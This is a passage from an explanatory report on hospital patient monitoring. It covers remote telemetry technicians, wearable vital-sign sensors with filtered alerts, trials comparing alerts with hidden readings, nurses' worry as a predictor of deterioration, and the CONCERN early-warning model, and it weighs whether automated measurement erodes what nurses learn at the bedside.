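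Ruppel and Funk also explain how the watchers could dismiss so many alarms. After speaking to a nurse who was dealing with a problem, a watcher dismissed further alarms about it. A watcher can often identify a false alarm from the trace alone, but needs context from the bedside to judge whether a true alarm matters for a particular patient. Getting that context means phoning the nurse, and too many calls could tire the nurse as much as the alarms did.

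### When nobody answers

Sandau and Funk discuss a 78-year-old woman with dementia and sepsis whose remote technician noticed her heart slowing. He phoned the ward, but her nurse was busy with another patient and somebody put him on hold. While he waited, he watched her heart slow further and then stop. He called again, but nobody picked up. He wondered whether staff were already treating her or whether the trace was wrong. Meanwhile, her nurse had come in to do the morning checks, six hours after the previous full assessment, and found her without a pulse, and she died.

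The technician read the trace correctly, but he could not tell what the silence on the ward meant. Sandau and Funk also question whether anyone looked at her during those six hours. They suspect that staff sometimes rely on telemetry instead of closer observation, though a heart trace is a poor substitute for seeing how a patient is breathing. If they are right, remote monitoring can leave the technician short of context and also reduce what the nurse knows about the patient.

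Something similar happened in 2022 at a Memphis hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Care Deficiencies and Leaders' Inadequate Reviews of a Patient Who Died* (2024). A patient's heart rate dropped from the seventies to 38. The technician called the assigned nurse twice, not knowing that the nurse had gone to a training session. The nurse in charge had not assigned a replacement and told inspectors that all the nurses on the floor were responsible for the patient. The technician then sent a voice message to the whole ward, and two nurses responded.

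Hospital policy gave the technician about a minute to try the assigned nurse, the charge nurse and the ward's landline before calling the cardiac arrest team. The technician never called that team. When the patient's heart stopped, about five minutes after the first alarm, the technician asked for the rapid response team, which treats patients who are deteriorating but not in cardiac arrest. Asked why, the technician said, "I'm not there and I don't know if the patient is unconscious". The policy sensibly required the technician to know only that nobody had answered, not whether the patient was conscious. The inspectors concluded that the delays may have affected the outcome.

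Technicians also need permission to act. At the VA hospital in Nashville, written policy allowed only the patient's nurse or the charge nurse to call the rapid response team, but technicians called it when they couldn't reach either nurse. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Deficiencies within the Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Service* (2020) recommended changing the policy to match what the technicians did.

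Nobody knows how often such failures harm patients. 2 Minute Medicine reports that technicians at the Cleveland Clinic could not reach the bedside nurse during seven arrests in the 13 months, but that escalating to a head nurse worked.

### Software that picks the patient

By about 2019 the Cleveland Clinic had largely stopped asking technicians to watch heart traces continuously. In the clinic's *Advanced Technology and Innovative Staffing Push the Envelope in Cardiac Monitoring*, Cantillon describes a dozen technicians covering 1,100 to 1,200 patients, about 100 each. An algorithm scores every patient using the reason for monitoring, any change in vital signs from the patient's own recent average, and the monitor's alarms, which doctors had weighted according to the evidence for each. When the score passes a threshold, the patient's tile on the screen turns red. The technician opens it,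 reads the live trace, vital-sign trends and laboratory results, and decides whether to call.

This gives technicians some of the context they lacked, because the score reflects what is normal for each patient and technicians can see the medical record before phoning. They still can't see the patient, and they now give little attention to anyone whose tile stays the normal colour. Their job is now to handle exceptions, and a nurse handles whatever they pass on.

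Cantillon says a third to a half of the patients with red tiles need some action, compared with less than 1% of alarms in traditional systems. He also told Practical Patient Care that early detection was approaching 90%. He invented the system, and both figures come from interviews, so they are weaker evidence than the JAMA study. The unit still phoned nurses often. According to Advisory Board, it made 77,000 calls to them in April 2019, or more than two a day for each monitored patient.

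## Wearable sensors on general wards

Telemetry monitors the heart, and only in patients for whom a doctor has ordered it. For most other patients on a general ward, a nurse measures pulse, breathing, blood pressure and oxygen level every few hours. Wearable sensors can monitor these patients continuously. A typical set includes a chest patch and a finger clip, and sometimes an arm cuff. It sends readings over the hospital's wireless network to a screen at the nurses' station and often to the nurse's phone.

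A nurse who measures vital signs every four hours collects about a dozen readings of each over two days, and sees the patient each time. A sensor that records every 15 seconds collects 11,520 in the same period, but it can do so without anyone seeing the patient.

The nurse also uses the readings to work out an early warning score, which gives points for each vital sign outside its normal range. A high total means the nurse has to check more often or call a doctor. Many wearable sensors can't supply the whole score, because they measure only some of the vital signs and can't detect whether the patient is alert or confused.

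### Between one check and the next

To find out what nurses miss between rounds, researchers have put sensors on patients and hidden the readings from staff. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such studies of surgical patients on general wards at the Cleveland Clinic. In the first, by Sun and colleagues, 21% of patients spent at least ten minutes per hour with their blood oxygen below 90%. Nurses who checked every four hours missed more than 90% of the episodes in which blood oxygen stayed below that level for a full hour. In the second, by Turan and colleagues, nurses missed about half of the episodes in which blood pressure stayed low for at least 15 minutes.

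The gap between checks explains much of why nurses miss low-oxygen episodes, but probably not all of it. If a nurse checks every 240 minutes and a patient's oxygen is low for 60, the check should fall within the episode about one time in four, but the nurses caught fewer than one in ten. One likely reason is that the visit changes the reading. Waking a drowsy patient and asking about pain makes the patient breathe more deeply, and the oxygen level may recover before the nurse writes it down. Nurses may also be late with checks at night. If the visit does change the reading, more frequent rounds would not fully replace a sensor, which can measure a sleeping patient.

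Sensors also detect abnormal readings long before staff suspect a problem. Jensen, Eriksen and colleagues, in *Time to detection of serious adverse events by continuous vital sign monitoring*, studied 505 patients after major abdominal surgery. The first severely abnormal reading came a median of 42.8 hours before a serious complication, while staff first suspected a problem a median of 13 minutes before it.

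Patients who recover well have abnormal readings too, so what looks like almost two days' warning may not be one. Guldager, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Vital signs during complication-free recovery after major surgery*, examined hidden sensor data from 600 Danish patients, 323 of whom had some complication within 30 days. Each patient's longest spell with oxygen below 88% lasted a median of nine minutes, with or without complications. The longest spells below 92% were longer in patients without complications, at 58 minutes against 40.

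The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers stopped using a patient's readings once staff had confirmed a complication, which left less time to record a long spell. They also counted all complications, including many presumably unrelated to breathing. Still, a short spell of low oxygen seems a poor guide to which patients are in trouble. Many of the episodes that nurses missed at the Cleveland Clinic may have been harmless, and a system that reported every one would send nurses to many patients who were going to recover anyway.

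### A year on two surgical wards

From October 2020 to October 2021, Khanna and colleagues also ran a trial on two wards of about 25 beds each at a hospital in Winston-Salem, North Carolina. Patients on both wards wore a wrist device that tracked oxygen, heart rhythm, breathing and blood pressure. On one ward, staff could see the readings and received alerts. On the other, the team turned off the screens, covered the wrist displays and disabled all alarms except those for extreme values. The wards swapped roles about every four weeks.

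An alert went to the nurse's phone if the patient's oxygen fell below 90%, the heart rate rose above 110, or the mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) fell below 65. If the nurse did not deal with it, the alert passed to other nurses on the floor and then to the unit manager.

The analysis covered 798 patients at higher risk of heart problems. They were either 65 or older, or at least 45 with a condition such as diabetes.

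| Outcome | Staff saw readings and alerts (404 patients) | Readings hidden (394 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen below 90%, median minutes in 48 hours | 70.8 | 103.5 |
| Heart rate above 110, median minutes in 48 hours | 66.0 | 72.6 |
| Mean arterial pressure below 65, median minutes in 48 hours | 0 | 0 |
| Patients who started oxygen therapy | 224 | 214 |
| Patients for whom staff called the rapid response team | 33 | 44 |
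| Patients who moved to intensive care | 21 | 31 |
| Deaths in hospital | 4 | 7 |

Only the difference in low-oxygen time was statistically significant. The median fell by almost a third, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the team estimated a reduction of only 14% (95% confidence interval 5% to 22%). The adjustment is open to criticism because it included death and transfer to intensive care, both of which monitoring might affect.

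Blood pressure had little room to improve, since most patients spent almost no time below the limit. The device estimated pressure from how long each pulse took to travel through the body, and nobody outside the company had validated its estimates. The counts of rapid response calls, transfers and deaths all favoured the alerts, but the researchers say the trial was at least ten times too small to test such outcomes. They are also unsure whether spending half an hour less with low oxygen over two days matters to patients.

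Nurses on both wards in the trial still measured vital signs by hand every four hours. Those who received alerts therefore kept their usual contact with patients and gained extra information. Because the trial added sensors to the manual rounds, it can't show how nurses' work changes when sensors replace those rounds.

The team also could not measure what the nurses did, because the nurses had recorded too little of their bedside work for the team to grade their responses as planned, on a four-step scale from no action to calling the emergency team. About the same share of patients started oxygen therapy in both groups, yet those whose nurses received alerts spent less time short of oxygen. Khanna and colleagues think these nurses may have given oxygen more effectively, or taken small steps such as repositioning a patient or encouraging deep breaths. This is plausible, but it means the nurses'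 most useful work may be missing from the data. They also suggest that alarm fatigue could explain why the alerts did not lead to more treatment, but they had no way to measure it.

Everyone on the wards knew about the trial, which may have made them more attentive. The hospital normally uses continuous monitoring, so nurses on the ward with hidden readings were working without a system they were used to. A hospital introducing sensors for the first time might see a different effect.

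### Deciding what is worth an alert

In a Danish trial published in 2025, Mølgaard and colleagues combined sensors with software that filters the alerts. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Continuous wireless monitoring of vital signs and automated alerts*, all 400 participants wore the sensors. Staff received alerts for one group, while the other group's data stayed hidden. Khanna and colleagues report that patients in the alert group averaged 47 fewer minutes a day with their oxygen saturation below 88%.

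In North Carolina the difference between the medians was about 16 minutes a day. The Danish figure, three times as large, is not directly comparable because it is a difference between means, which a few patients with very long episodes can change a great deal, and because the oxygen limit was different. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the Danish system's AI and phone display helped nurses make sense of the data, but neither trial tested that explanation.

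Wearable sensors need a filter for their alerts. Eske Aasvang, who developed the Danish system with Christian Meyhoff, says in Citeline's *AI Powered Patient Alert System Can Save Time and Lives* that unfiltered sensors would produce about 200 alerts per patient per day. A nurse with six patients would get about 50 an hour. The software holds back alerts for routine fluctuations, and the nurse's phone shows the remaining alerts and an overview of the patient's condition. Calling such systems "AI" may overstate what they do at present. In *The future of postoperative vital sign monitoring in general wards*, Aasvang and Meyhoff describe current versions as rule-based and note that large trials are scarce.

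In their summary of the Danish trial, Khanna and colleagues do not say whether manual checks continued in the alert group. The group with hidden data had the usual early warning score checks. If the alert group had them too, the trial did not test replacing the round either.

A hospital can also reduce alerts by choosing its limits more carefully. *Continuous Versus Intermittent Postoperative Monitoring on Surgical Ward Oxygen Interventions* describes a pilot trial with 150 surgical patients at the Cleveland Clinic. Beforehand, the researchers recorded hidden readings from 100 other patients and calculated how many alerts different limits and delays would have produced. They chose settings that would give about one alert per patient per day. In the trial, nurses could adjust the limits for their own patients, and the actual rate was 0.45.

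The nurses judged 60 of the 73 alerts useful, whereas only 1% of alarms needed action on the children's ward that Bonafide and colleagues filmed. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the nurses judged usefulness themselves and an alert can be useful without requiring treatment. Even so, the pilot shows that nurses don't have to spend their day sorting through false alarms.

It is less clear whether the alerts helped the patients. Nurses intervened 49 times in the alert group and 30 times in the group without alerts, mostly by increasing oxygen. Patients in the alert group spent 28% less time with abnormal vital signs overall, but the confidence interval ran from a 53% reduction to a 10% increase. They spent a median of 6.7 minutes with oxygen saturation below 85%, slightly more than the 4.6 minutes in the other group. Someone also told the nurses about each alert in person, which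 is harder to ignore than a phone and would be expensive to do all day on an ordinary ward.

The settings that kept alerts infrequent also left milder changes unreported. An oxygen level of 87%, for example, would have caused an alert in North Carolina but not under the pilot's initial settings. Nurses in the pilot still made rounds every four hours, so they had another chance to catch such changes. A hospital that adopted the same settings and dropped the rounds would lose that second chance.

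### In addition to the round, or instead of it

Several other trials also kept the manual checks. Downey, Randell and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Versus Intermittent Vital Signs Monitoring Using a Wearable, Wireless Patch*, compared patients who had both the patch and manual checks with patients who had only manual checks. *Trial of remote continuous versus intermittent NEWS monitoring after major surgery (TRaCINg)* used the same design, adding a chest patch to normal early warning score monitoring.

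*Surveillance of high-risk early postsurgical patients for real-time detection of complications* reports SHEPHERD, the largest of these trials, which also added sensors to standard care. If a patient's vital signs moved away from that patient's own baseline, the nurse received an alert and worked out a full early warning score before deciding what to do. Three months after surgery, 39.1% of patients with sensors had a new disability, against 43.7% of those without. But the trial stopped early because of COVID-19, and all 230 patients with sensors came from a single hospital, so the results are only descriptive. The gap could easily come from differences between the patients or hospitals.

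Pooling the studies doesn't settle whether the sensors help. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review published in October 2026, cites pooled analyses that found no significant difference in intensive care admissions, rapid response calls or length of stay. The estimates are very imprecise. The odds ratio for intensive care admissions was 0.82, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 2.67, so the sensors could greatly reduce admissions or greatly increase them. One analysis found 39% lower mortality with sensors, but others found no reduction.

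Even if sensors save lives when hospitals add them to nurses' rounds, they may not be a safe replacement for the rounds. A nurse who still does rounds will have seen the patient at most a few hours before an alert and can compare the alert with that visit. If sensors replace the rounds, an alert may be for a patient whom nobody has examined since the previous shift. The nurse would also miss anything else they could have learned during a round.

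Hospitals might still want to replace manual checks with wireless sensors to save time. *Workload associated with manual assessment of vital signs* (Sigvardt, Grønbaek and colleagues, 2024) timed both methods with 20 patients on a general ward in Denmark. Manual checks and their paperwork took a median of 14 minutes per patient per day, while setting up and maintaining three wireless sensors took 6 minutes. The median saving was 9.9 minutes, or about an hour a day for six patients.

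Those figures leave out the time nurses would spend answering alerts. A hospital saves time only if it stops the manual checks. If it keeps them, as the trials did, the sensors add about six minutes per patient per day. The 14 minutes cover the time a nurse spends measuring a patient at the bedside, which is much of what critics of substitution want to keep.

A hospital might move from one policy to the other without anyone deciding to, because nurses who can already see a patient's pulse on a screen may put off the next round. Trials whose protocols require regular manual checks may therefore be poor evidence of how often nurses make them once the trial is over. Vollam, Roman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinical Evaluation of a Real-Time Wearable System for Monitoring In-Hospital Ambulatory Patients* that very few studies have examined how wearable monitoring is used in practice,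 including how it affects the number of manual measurements.

*Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* should provide some of the missing data on nurses' responses. The trial began recruiting 200 surgical patients in October 2024. All wear sensors and receive standard care, including manual checks, but staff see the readings and alerts for only half. The main outcome is the time from when the device first detects deterioration to the first acknowledgement or clinical action. This measures the human response more directly than Khanna and colleagues could, although a nurse who acknowledges an alert hasn't necessarily helped the patient. Both groups still receive manual checks, so this trial also doesn't test whether sensors can replace them.

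### What nurses say about contact

No trial has tested substitution, so the best evidence on what nurses lose comes from asking them. *Nurses’ experiences with inhospital continuous monitoring of vital signs in general wards* (van Zeist - de Jonge, de Man-van Ginkel and colleagues, 2025) reviews nine studies, seven from the Netherlands and two from the UK. The studies draw on interviews and focus groups with 118 staff and a survey of another 58 nurses. The reviewers had low confidence in all four of their main findings, and most of the studies took place while the sensors were being introduced or soon after.

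In all nine studies, nurses valued the chance to notice deterioration earlier. Many also said that sensors saved time, especially on evening and night shifts, when each nurse has more patients. Others found that attaching devices, replacing parts and finding patients in the software created extra work.

Nurses in two of the studies feared that sensors would reduce their contact with patients, but the studies did not measure whether contact fell. Some thought that less time with patients need not be a loss. One said that "quantity time might become quality time", presumably because a nurse who isn't taking a pulse can talk to the patient instead, though the nurse might just as easily spend the time with somebody else.

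Staff did go into patients' rooms less often on a UK COVID-19 isolation ward, where Buss and colleagues interviewed 15 staff for a study published in 2023. This was a benefit during an epidemic, since every visit carried a risk of infection. One member of staff found it reassuring to walk past, look at the readings and decide whom to see first. Isolation also makes manual checks slow. In Sigvardt and colleagues' study, manual checks took 22 minutes a day for isolated patients, compared with 6.6 minutes for the sensors. Interviews can't establish whether staff on the COVID ward missed anything by going in less often, and ordinary wards don't have the same reason to keep nurses out.

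The sensors also could not monitor some patients on the COVID ward. They did not work for people with cold hands, and confused or restless patients pulled them off. Confusion can be a sign of deterioration, so some of the patients who most need monitoring may be the hardest to monitor with a sensor. If a hospital reserves manual checks for patients who can't wear one, nurses' rounds will include a larger share of difficult patients.

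Nurses in the reviewed studies also insisted on assessing patients themselves because the same reading can mean different things. A patient's pulse and breathing speed up during washing and dressing, for example. A nurse in the room can see the reason, but one checking a phone down the corridor has to guess, ask a colleague or walk to the room.

### Three years on one ward

The nurses who had used the sensors longest worked on an 18-bed cancer surgery ward at a university hospital in the Netherlands. In 2018, the ward introduced the same brand of wrist device as the North Carolina hospital. For *Three Years of Continuous Vital Signs Monitoring on the General Surgical Ward* (2024), van Noort, Becking-Verhaar and colleagues interviewed ten of its nurses and five patients in 2021.

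On this ward, the device took most of the measurements that nurses used to take by hand and sent them to the electronic record, which calculated the early warning score automatically. Nurses still went to the bedside at least three times a day to determine the score.

The nurses were sceptical at first but had become enthusiastic. One told the group that "three years later we cannot work without it". Nurses could often act sooner when a patient deteriorated during the night, which previously they might not have noticed until the morning round. Unplanned admissions to intensive care had also fallen since 2018, though that doesn't prove the sensors caused the fall.

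The nurses had also become better at interpreting alarms. When the device was new, they went to the patient for every alarm, even when it was clearly false. For example, the device sometimes showed no breathing when a patient slept on one side. After three years, nurses avoided unnecessary visits by first checking the patient's oxygen, heart rate and position, and some of this information now came from the screen.

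Some of the same nurses said that when they measured vital signs three times a day, they always noticed a change in the score. With readings constantly on display, changes stood out less, and the nurses worried about overlooking small ones. They also said that some colleagues really examined their patients, while others looked only at the numbers. This resembles Endsley and Kiris's explanation for their laboratory results, that people take in less when they watch a process passively. A nurse who measures and records a pulse of 96 has a moment to compare it with the 82 from the previous round, whereas a pulse on a screen may drift from 82 to 96 without any such moment.

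This is the most direct evidence from a ward that sensors can reduce what nurses know about their patients, but it is weak. It comes from the impressions of ten nurses. Four of them were "key users", who had extra training and supported their colleagues in using the device, so the group may have viewed it more favourably than the rest of the staff did. Nobody tested whether the nurses missed more changes than before. They may well have caught more overall, since they previously had no readings for most of the night.

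Another part of the problem on this ward was that alarms appeared on the patient's wrist and on screens in the nurses' station and lunchroom, but did not go to a pager. A nurse who was busy with one patient got no warning about another. The interviewers raised the idea of a dedicated nurse who would receive all the alarms, dismiss the false ones and warn the nurse responsible. Some nurses saw this as useful support, particularly for new graduates. Most wanted to keep final responsibility for their patients' vital signs and to examine patients themselves before acting. They objected partly because a dedicated nurse would know the numbers for everyone on the ward but have less contact with each patient.

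The sensors may also change which patients a ward receives. In the nine-study review, nurses worried that doctors would be slower to move a sick patient to intensive care, or quicker to send one back, because the ward had continuous monitoring. A nurse on the Dutch ward described receiving a patient from intensive care who had unstable breathing and a high early warning score. The nurse said she or he could not watch the patient constantly. If this happens often, wards will have to care for sicker patients with fewer nurses than intensive care has, even if the software filters alerts perfectly.

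## What nurses notice during routine checks

Nurses may notice things during a round that nobody asked them to measure. Whether sensors can safely replace the round depends partly on what they learn this way, because a hospital would lose little if nurses only collected vital signs.

### What happens on a round

*Why vital signs observations are delayed and interrupted on acute hospital wards* (Hope, Dall'Ora and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 16 general wards in four hospitals in the south of England. Two researchers shadowed staff and observed 128 hours of daytime work, in which staff took 715 sets of vital signs. The researchers used a tablet to time each set and anything unrelated to vital signs that staff did along the way. They called these activities interruptions and counted 1,127 of them, half lasting 27 seconds or less.

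| Type of interruption | Number | Share of interruption time | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the ward combines with the round | 380 | 23.3% | Asking about pain or nausea, taking a food order |
| Help given because staff were nearby | 339 | 41.9% | Fetching a blanket, helping someone drink, changing a dressing |
| Work with colleagues | 159 | 15.7% | Answering a question, planning care |
| Patient absent or busy | 24 | 3.9% | Patient in the toilet or with a visitor |
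| Urgent requests from elsewhere | 22 | 5.1% | Call bells, equipment alarms |
| Too little detail to classify | 203 | 10.1% | Mostly conversations |

Almost two-thirds of the interruption time went on the first two types, a little under a minute per set of vital signs. This was mostly care for the patient whose vital signs staff had come to take, or for someone in a nearby bed, so "interruption" is an odd word for much of it. Some of this care began when staff noticed that a patient needed water or clean sheets.

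Very few of the interruptions came from call bells. Hope and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which patients avoided ringing for fear of seeming difficult and waited for a nurse to appear. A patient in a separate Oxford study said they didn't like to use the bell all the time and would wait if the problem "wasn't terrible". The round gives such patients a chance to mention things they would not ring about.

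Rounds are less good at reaching the patients who need them most. Early warning score protocols set a checking interval for each patient, but 15 of the 16 wards planned rounds at fixed times, then moved them to fit around meals, doctors' visits and staff shortages. One ward leader said the 10:30 checks had taken place at 13:30 that day. Hope and colleagues think this may explain why audits elsewhere found that the sickest patients, who are due checks most often, miss the most of them.

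The study shows that staff had many opportunities to learn about patients, but the observers did not record what staff noticed or whether it changed anyone's treatment. They also did not observe rounds at night, when staff may be less likely to talk to patients. Registered nurses took only half the sets, and assistants and students took the rest, so the person who notices something on a round may not be the one who later has to interpret an alert.

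### Worry as a reason to call for help

Research on "nurse worry" provides better evidence on what nurses notice. Hospitals usually tell nurses to call a rapid response team when a patient's vital signs pass a threshold. Many also let nurses call just because they are worried.

*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviews 18 studies to identify what makes nurses worry about a patient. It merges 170 descriptions from those studies into 37 signs and groups these under ten indicators. Four are changes in breathing, circulation, temperature and mental state. The others are agitation, pain, a recovery that isn't going as expected, a patient who reports feeling unwell, a patient whose appearance or behavior seems wrong to the nurse, and a feeling that something is wrong that the nurse can't explain.

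Some of these signs overlap with vital signs, and a sensor could catch a faster breathing rate. But many are changes from how a patient usually looks or behaves. Nurses described patients who were paler than usual, pressed the buzzer more often or did not have their normal face. To notice such a change, a nurse needs to have seen the patient before or talked to someone who has.

In seven of the 18 studies, nurses reported worry before the vital signs got worse. Most of the evidence was retrospective, however, so nurses may have remembered their worry more clearly when the patient deteriorated than when the patient recovered.

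### How well worry predicts deterioration

Douw and her colleagues avoided relying on memory by asking nurses to record their worry before anyone knew the outcome. The researchers turned nine of the ten indicators into a checklist, leaving out the unexplained sense that something is wrong. Nurses on three Dutch surgical wards completed it every shift and whenever they felt worried. *Capturing early signs of deterioration* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2017) reports that 102 of 3,522 patients died unexpectedly or had an unplanned move to intensive or high-dependency care. Nurses had expressed worry more often about these patients than about the others, even when vital signs had changed only slightly.

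In the same patients, worry alone predicted these events slightly less well than vital signs did. The area under the curve, a common measure of prediction, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the event above one who doesn't. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect score gets 1. Worry reached 0.81, the nine indicators 0.85 and the early warning score 0.86. The indicators and the early warning score together reached 0.91, which suggests that nurses noticed something the vital signs didn't show.

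Nurses' worry predicted deterioration better at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four units to rate each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and again if their view changed. A score of 2 or more meant that the nurse thought the patient was deteriorating. The scores predicted a move to intensive care within 24 hours with an area under the curve of at least 0.92. Patients normally had a 0.15% chance per day of such a move, but after a score of 4 it was 5.8%. Three reviewers who did not know the scores examined 492 cases in which nurses had suspected deterioration, and at least two of them agreed with the nurse in 380 cases (77%), a rate that few intensive care alarms approach.

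In *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale*, Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues (2024) tested a nine-item scale at a hospital near Brussels. It covers signs such as restlessness, altered skin colour and a staring gaze. Within 24 hours, ten of the 313 patients died, needed an emergency resuscitation call or moved unexpectedly to intensive care. The scale had flagged nine of them, while the National Early Warning Score, the vital-sign score used in UK hospitals, had flagged three at its usual threshold of 5. With only ten such patients, two or three different cases would change the result a great deal. The scale also had more false positives than the National Early Warning Score, and 22 of the 31 patients it flagged had none of these events.

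These studies probably overstate how well nurses' worry predicts events. Nurses usually know the vital signs when they say how worried they are, so some of their accuracy comes from those readings. Romero-Brufau and colleagues could not separate intuition from conscious analysis. The improvement from 0.86 to 0.91 on the Dutch wards is therefore more informative than the higher figures for worry by itself. A nurse's worry can also help cause the event it is supposed to predict. At the Mayo Clinic, nurses phoned a doctor or another clinician at least 93% of the times their worry score rose to 2 or more during a shift. Some of those calls presumably led to transfers to intensive care that then counted as correct predictions.

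A nurse's worry also depends on experience. At the Mayo Clinic, reviewers agreed with 68% of first-year nurses' suspicions and 79% of those of more experienced nurses. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, a review from August 2026, similarly found that senior nurses talked about knowing the patient, while novices relied mainly on physiological signs. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) notes that it isn't always clear what nurses mean by "worry".

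*Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) reports 18,727 sets of measurements in the Dutch data in which the vital signs were normal. Nurses expressed worry in 605 of these cases, or about 3%, and called the doctor 62 times. More than half of the calls led to an intervention that the patient needed, which weakens the objection that using worry as a trigger would make doctors spend their time on false alarms. But useful calls of this kind were rare, perhaps one for every few hundred normal sets, so a hospital that dropped the round might lose them without noticing for some time.

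### When the score is zero

Nurses on a surgical ward in Oxford described worrying about patients who had not crossed any warning threshold. Areia, King and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 nurses and 15 patients there for *Experiences of current vital signs monitoring practices and views of wearable monitoring*. One nurse recalled telling colleagues that a patient was not right and hearing that "his early warning score is zero he's fine", after which the patient deteriorated. Another said that having nursed someone before made it easier to recognise when something was out of character.

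The nurses used vital signs partly to persuade other people. When a patient worried them but the score was too low for escalation, they gathered whatever data they could and presented it to a doctor. One nurse said that whether this worked depended on who answered the phone, because "some people will believe you some people won't". *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, published in 2026, lists the same difficulty among the barriers to getting help. Although a score makes it easier to call about a patient who passes the threshold, it can make calls about other patients harder to justify.

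These nurses also learned things from taking a measurement by hand that the reading did not show. A monitor gives a pulse rate, but a nurse with two fingers on the wrist can feel whether the pulse is bounding or weak. Many nurses went back to measuring by hand when an automatic reading worried them.

Patients and nurses both feared that continuous monitoring would mean less contact. One patient expected a wearable sensor to suit the nurses more than the patients, because nurses would stop coming round. But the nurses liked being able to glance at a monitor when they were busy, and some thought it would show a slow fall in blood pressure sooner than a check four hours later. One nurse said monitoring felt safer and made her better at her job, but that wearables might make some people lazy. The interviewers raised wearables only at the end, as an idea, so these answers are predictions about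 a device the ward did not yet use.

### Finding worry in the record

A patient's electronic record can show signs that a nurse is worried even when the nurse doesn't say so. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient may go back after an hour instead of waiting for the next round, and the record shows the time of that visit. Sarah Rossetti of Columbia University and her colleagues used such signs to build an early warning system called CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses).

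*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* explains that nurses write down their concerns in places such as the comments beside a measurement, but other staff rarely read them. With a paper chart, a nurse could circle a worrying value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. Electronic records had nothing that stood out in the same way.

CONCERN uses signs that a nurse has started watching a patient more closely. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, these include how often and when nurses assess the patient. A machine-learning model combines these signs with nurses' notes and other data in the record. Every hour, it gives each patient a green, yellow or red score that both doctors and nurses can see.

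Rossetti and colleagues published a trial of the system in Nature Medicine in April 2025. They randomised hospital units rather than individual patients, so either everyone on a unit had the scores or no one did. The trial ran for a year on 74 units in two US health systems. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports 60,893 hospital stays, about half of them on units with CONCERN.

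On those units, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% on the others. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research for doctors, calculates that this is one death avoided for every 250 patients. CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* puts the reduction in the risk of death at 35.6%. The raw percentages give a 42% reduction, so the smaller figure presumably adjusts for differences between the units or their patients. Hospital stays were 11.2% shorter and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower.

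Unplanned transfers to intensive care, however, rose by 24.9%. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed these transfers among the outcomes the system should reduce. Since deaths fell, the most likely explanation is that staff recognised more patients in trouble and moved them in time, which makes it harder to treat every unplanned transfer as a failure. More transfers also require more intensive care capacity, which Liu, a clinician who reviewed the trial for JournalFeed, advises hospitals to add before they adopt such a system.

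This is the best evidence that nurses' decisions about whom to check contain useful information. But the trial tested a package that included the model, the coloured scores and whatever staff did in response, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from nurses' behaviour and how much from the other data.

CONCERN also gets part of its information from departures from routine. If nurses checked every patient at exactly six, ten and two, nobody could tell from the timing which patients worried them. Nor could anyone tell from the timing of a sensor that measures everybody once a minute. A hospital that replaced manual checks with sensors would therefore give the model many more vital signs but might remove one of its better clues, unless nurses' extra visits still left some record.

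### Does losing the check mean losing the knowledge?

The case for thinking that routine work produces context has three premises:

1. When nurses check patients, and when they choose to check them more often, they pick up information that the vital signs don't contain.
2. Automating the measurements removes many of the occasions for picking it up.
3. Nothing else in the nurse's day replaces what is lost.

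If all three are true, a nurse who answers an alert after automation will know less about the patient than one who had been making rounds.

The Dutch wards and CONCERN support the first premise fairly well, but the studies of worry don't show what the nurse was doing when the worry began. A nurse taking a patient's blood pressure might notice that the patient has turned grey, but could also notice it while handing out medicines or helping with a wash. Hope and colleagues recorded what happened on rounds, and the worry studies recorded what nurses thought, but neither connected the two.

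The second premise, that remote monitoring would reduce contact with patients, lacks direct evidence. Hope and colleagues say only that it might, and they studied wards where staff still took vital signs at the bedside. The Oxford nurses were guessing about its effect. Trials of wearable sensors mostly kept the manual checks, so they don't show what happens without them. Nurses have plenty of other reasons to go to a patient and might go nearly as often. But on a short-staffed ward, the round may be the only visit that reliably takes place.

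Defenders of automation can accept the first two premises and reject the third. A nurse who no longer has to take everyone's blood pressure can spend that time on the patients who need a visit, rather than on whoever is next on the round. On the English wards, extra care for patients took just under a minute per set of vital signs, or about five minutes a day for a patient checked every four hours. In Denmark, Sigvardt and colleagues found that sensors saved about ten minutes per patient per day, before counting the time spent on alerts. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different countries, but it suggests that nurses could keep giving this care and still save time. The English study also gives little reason to think that the existing round sends nurses to the right patients at the right time.

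If nurses use the readings to choose whom to visit, they will see more of the patients with abnormal vital signs and less of those with normal ones. The information most likely to be lost is about patients whose vital signs are still normal but who look or behave differently from the day before. These patients would come last on a list sorted by readings, and some of them won't ring the bell. A hospital could reduce this risk by keeping at least one visit per shift regardless of the readings and asking the nurse to record a worry score afterwards, much as the Mayo Clinic's nurses did at the start of their shifts.

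## Deterioration alerts that pass through a nurse

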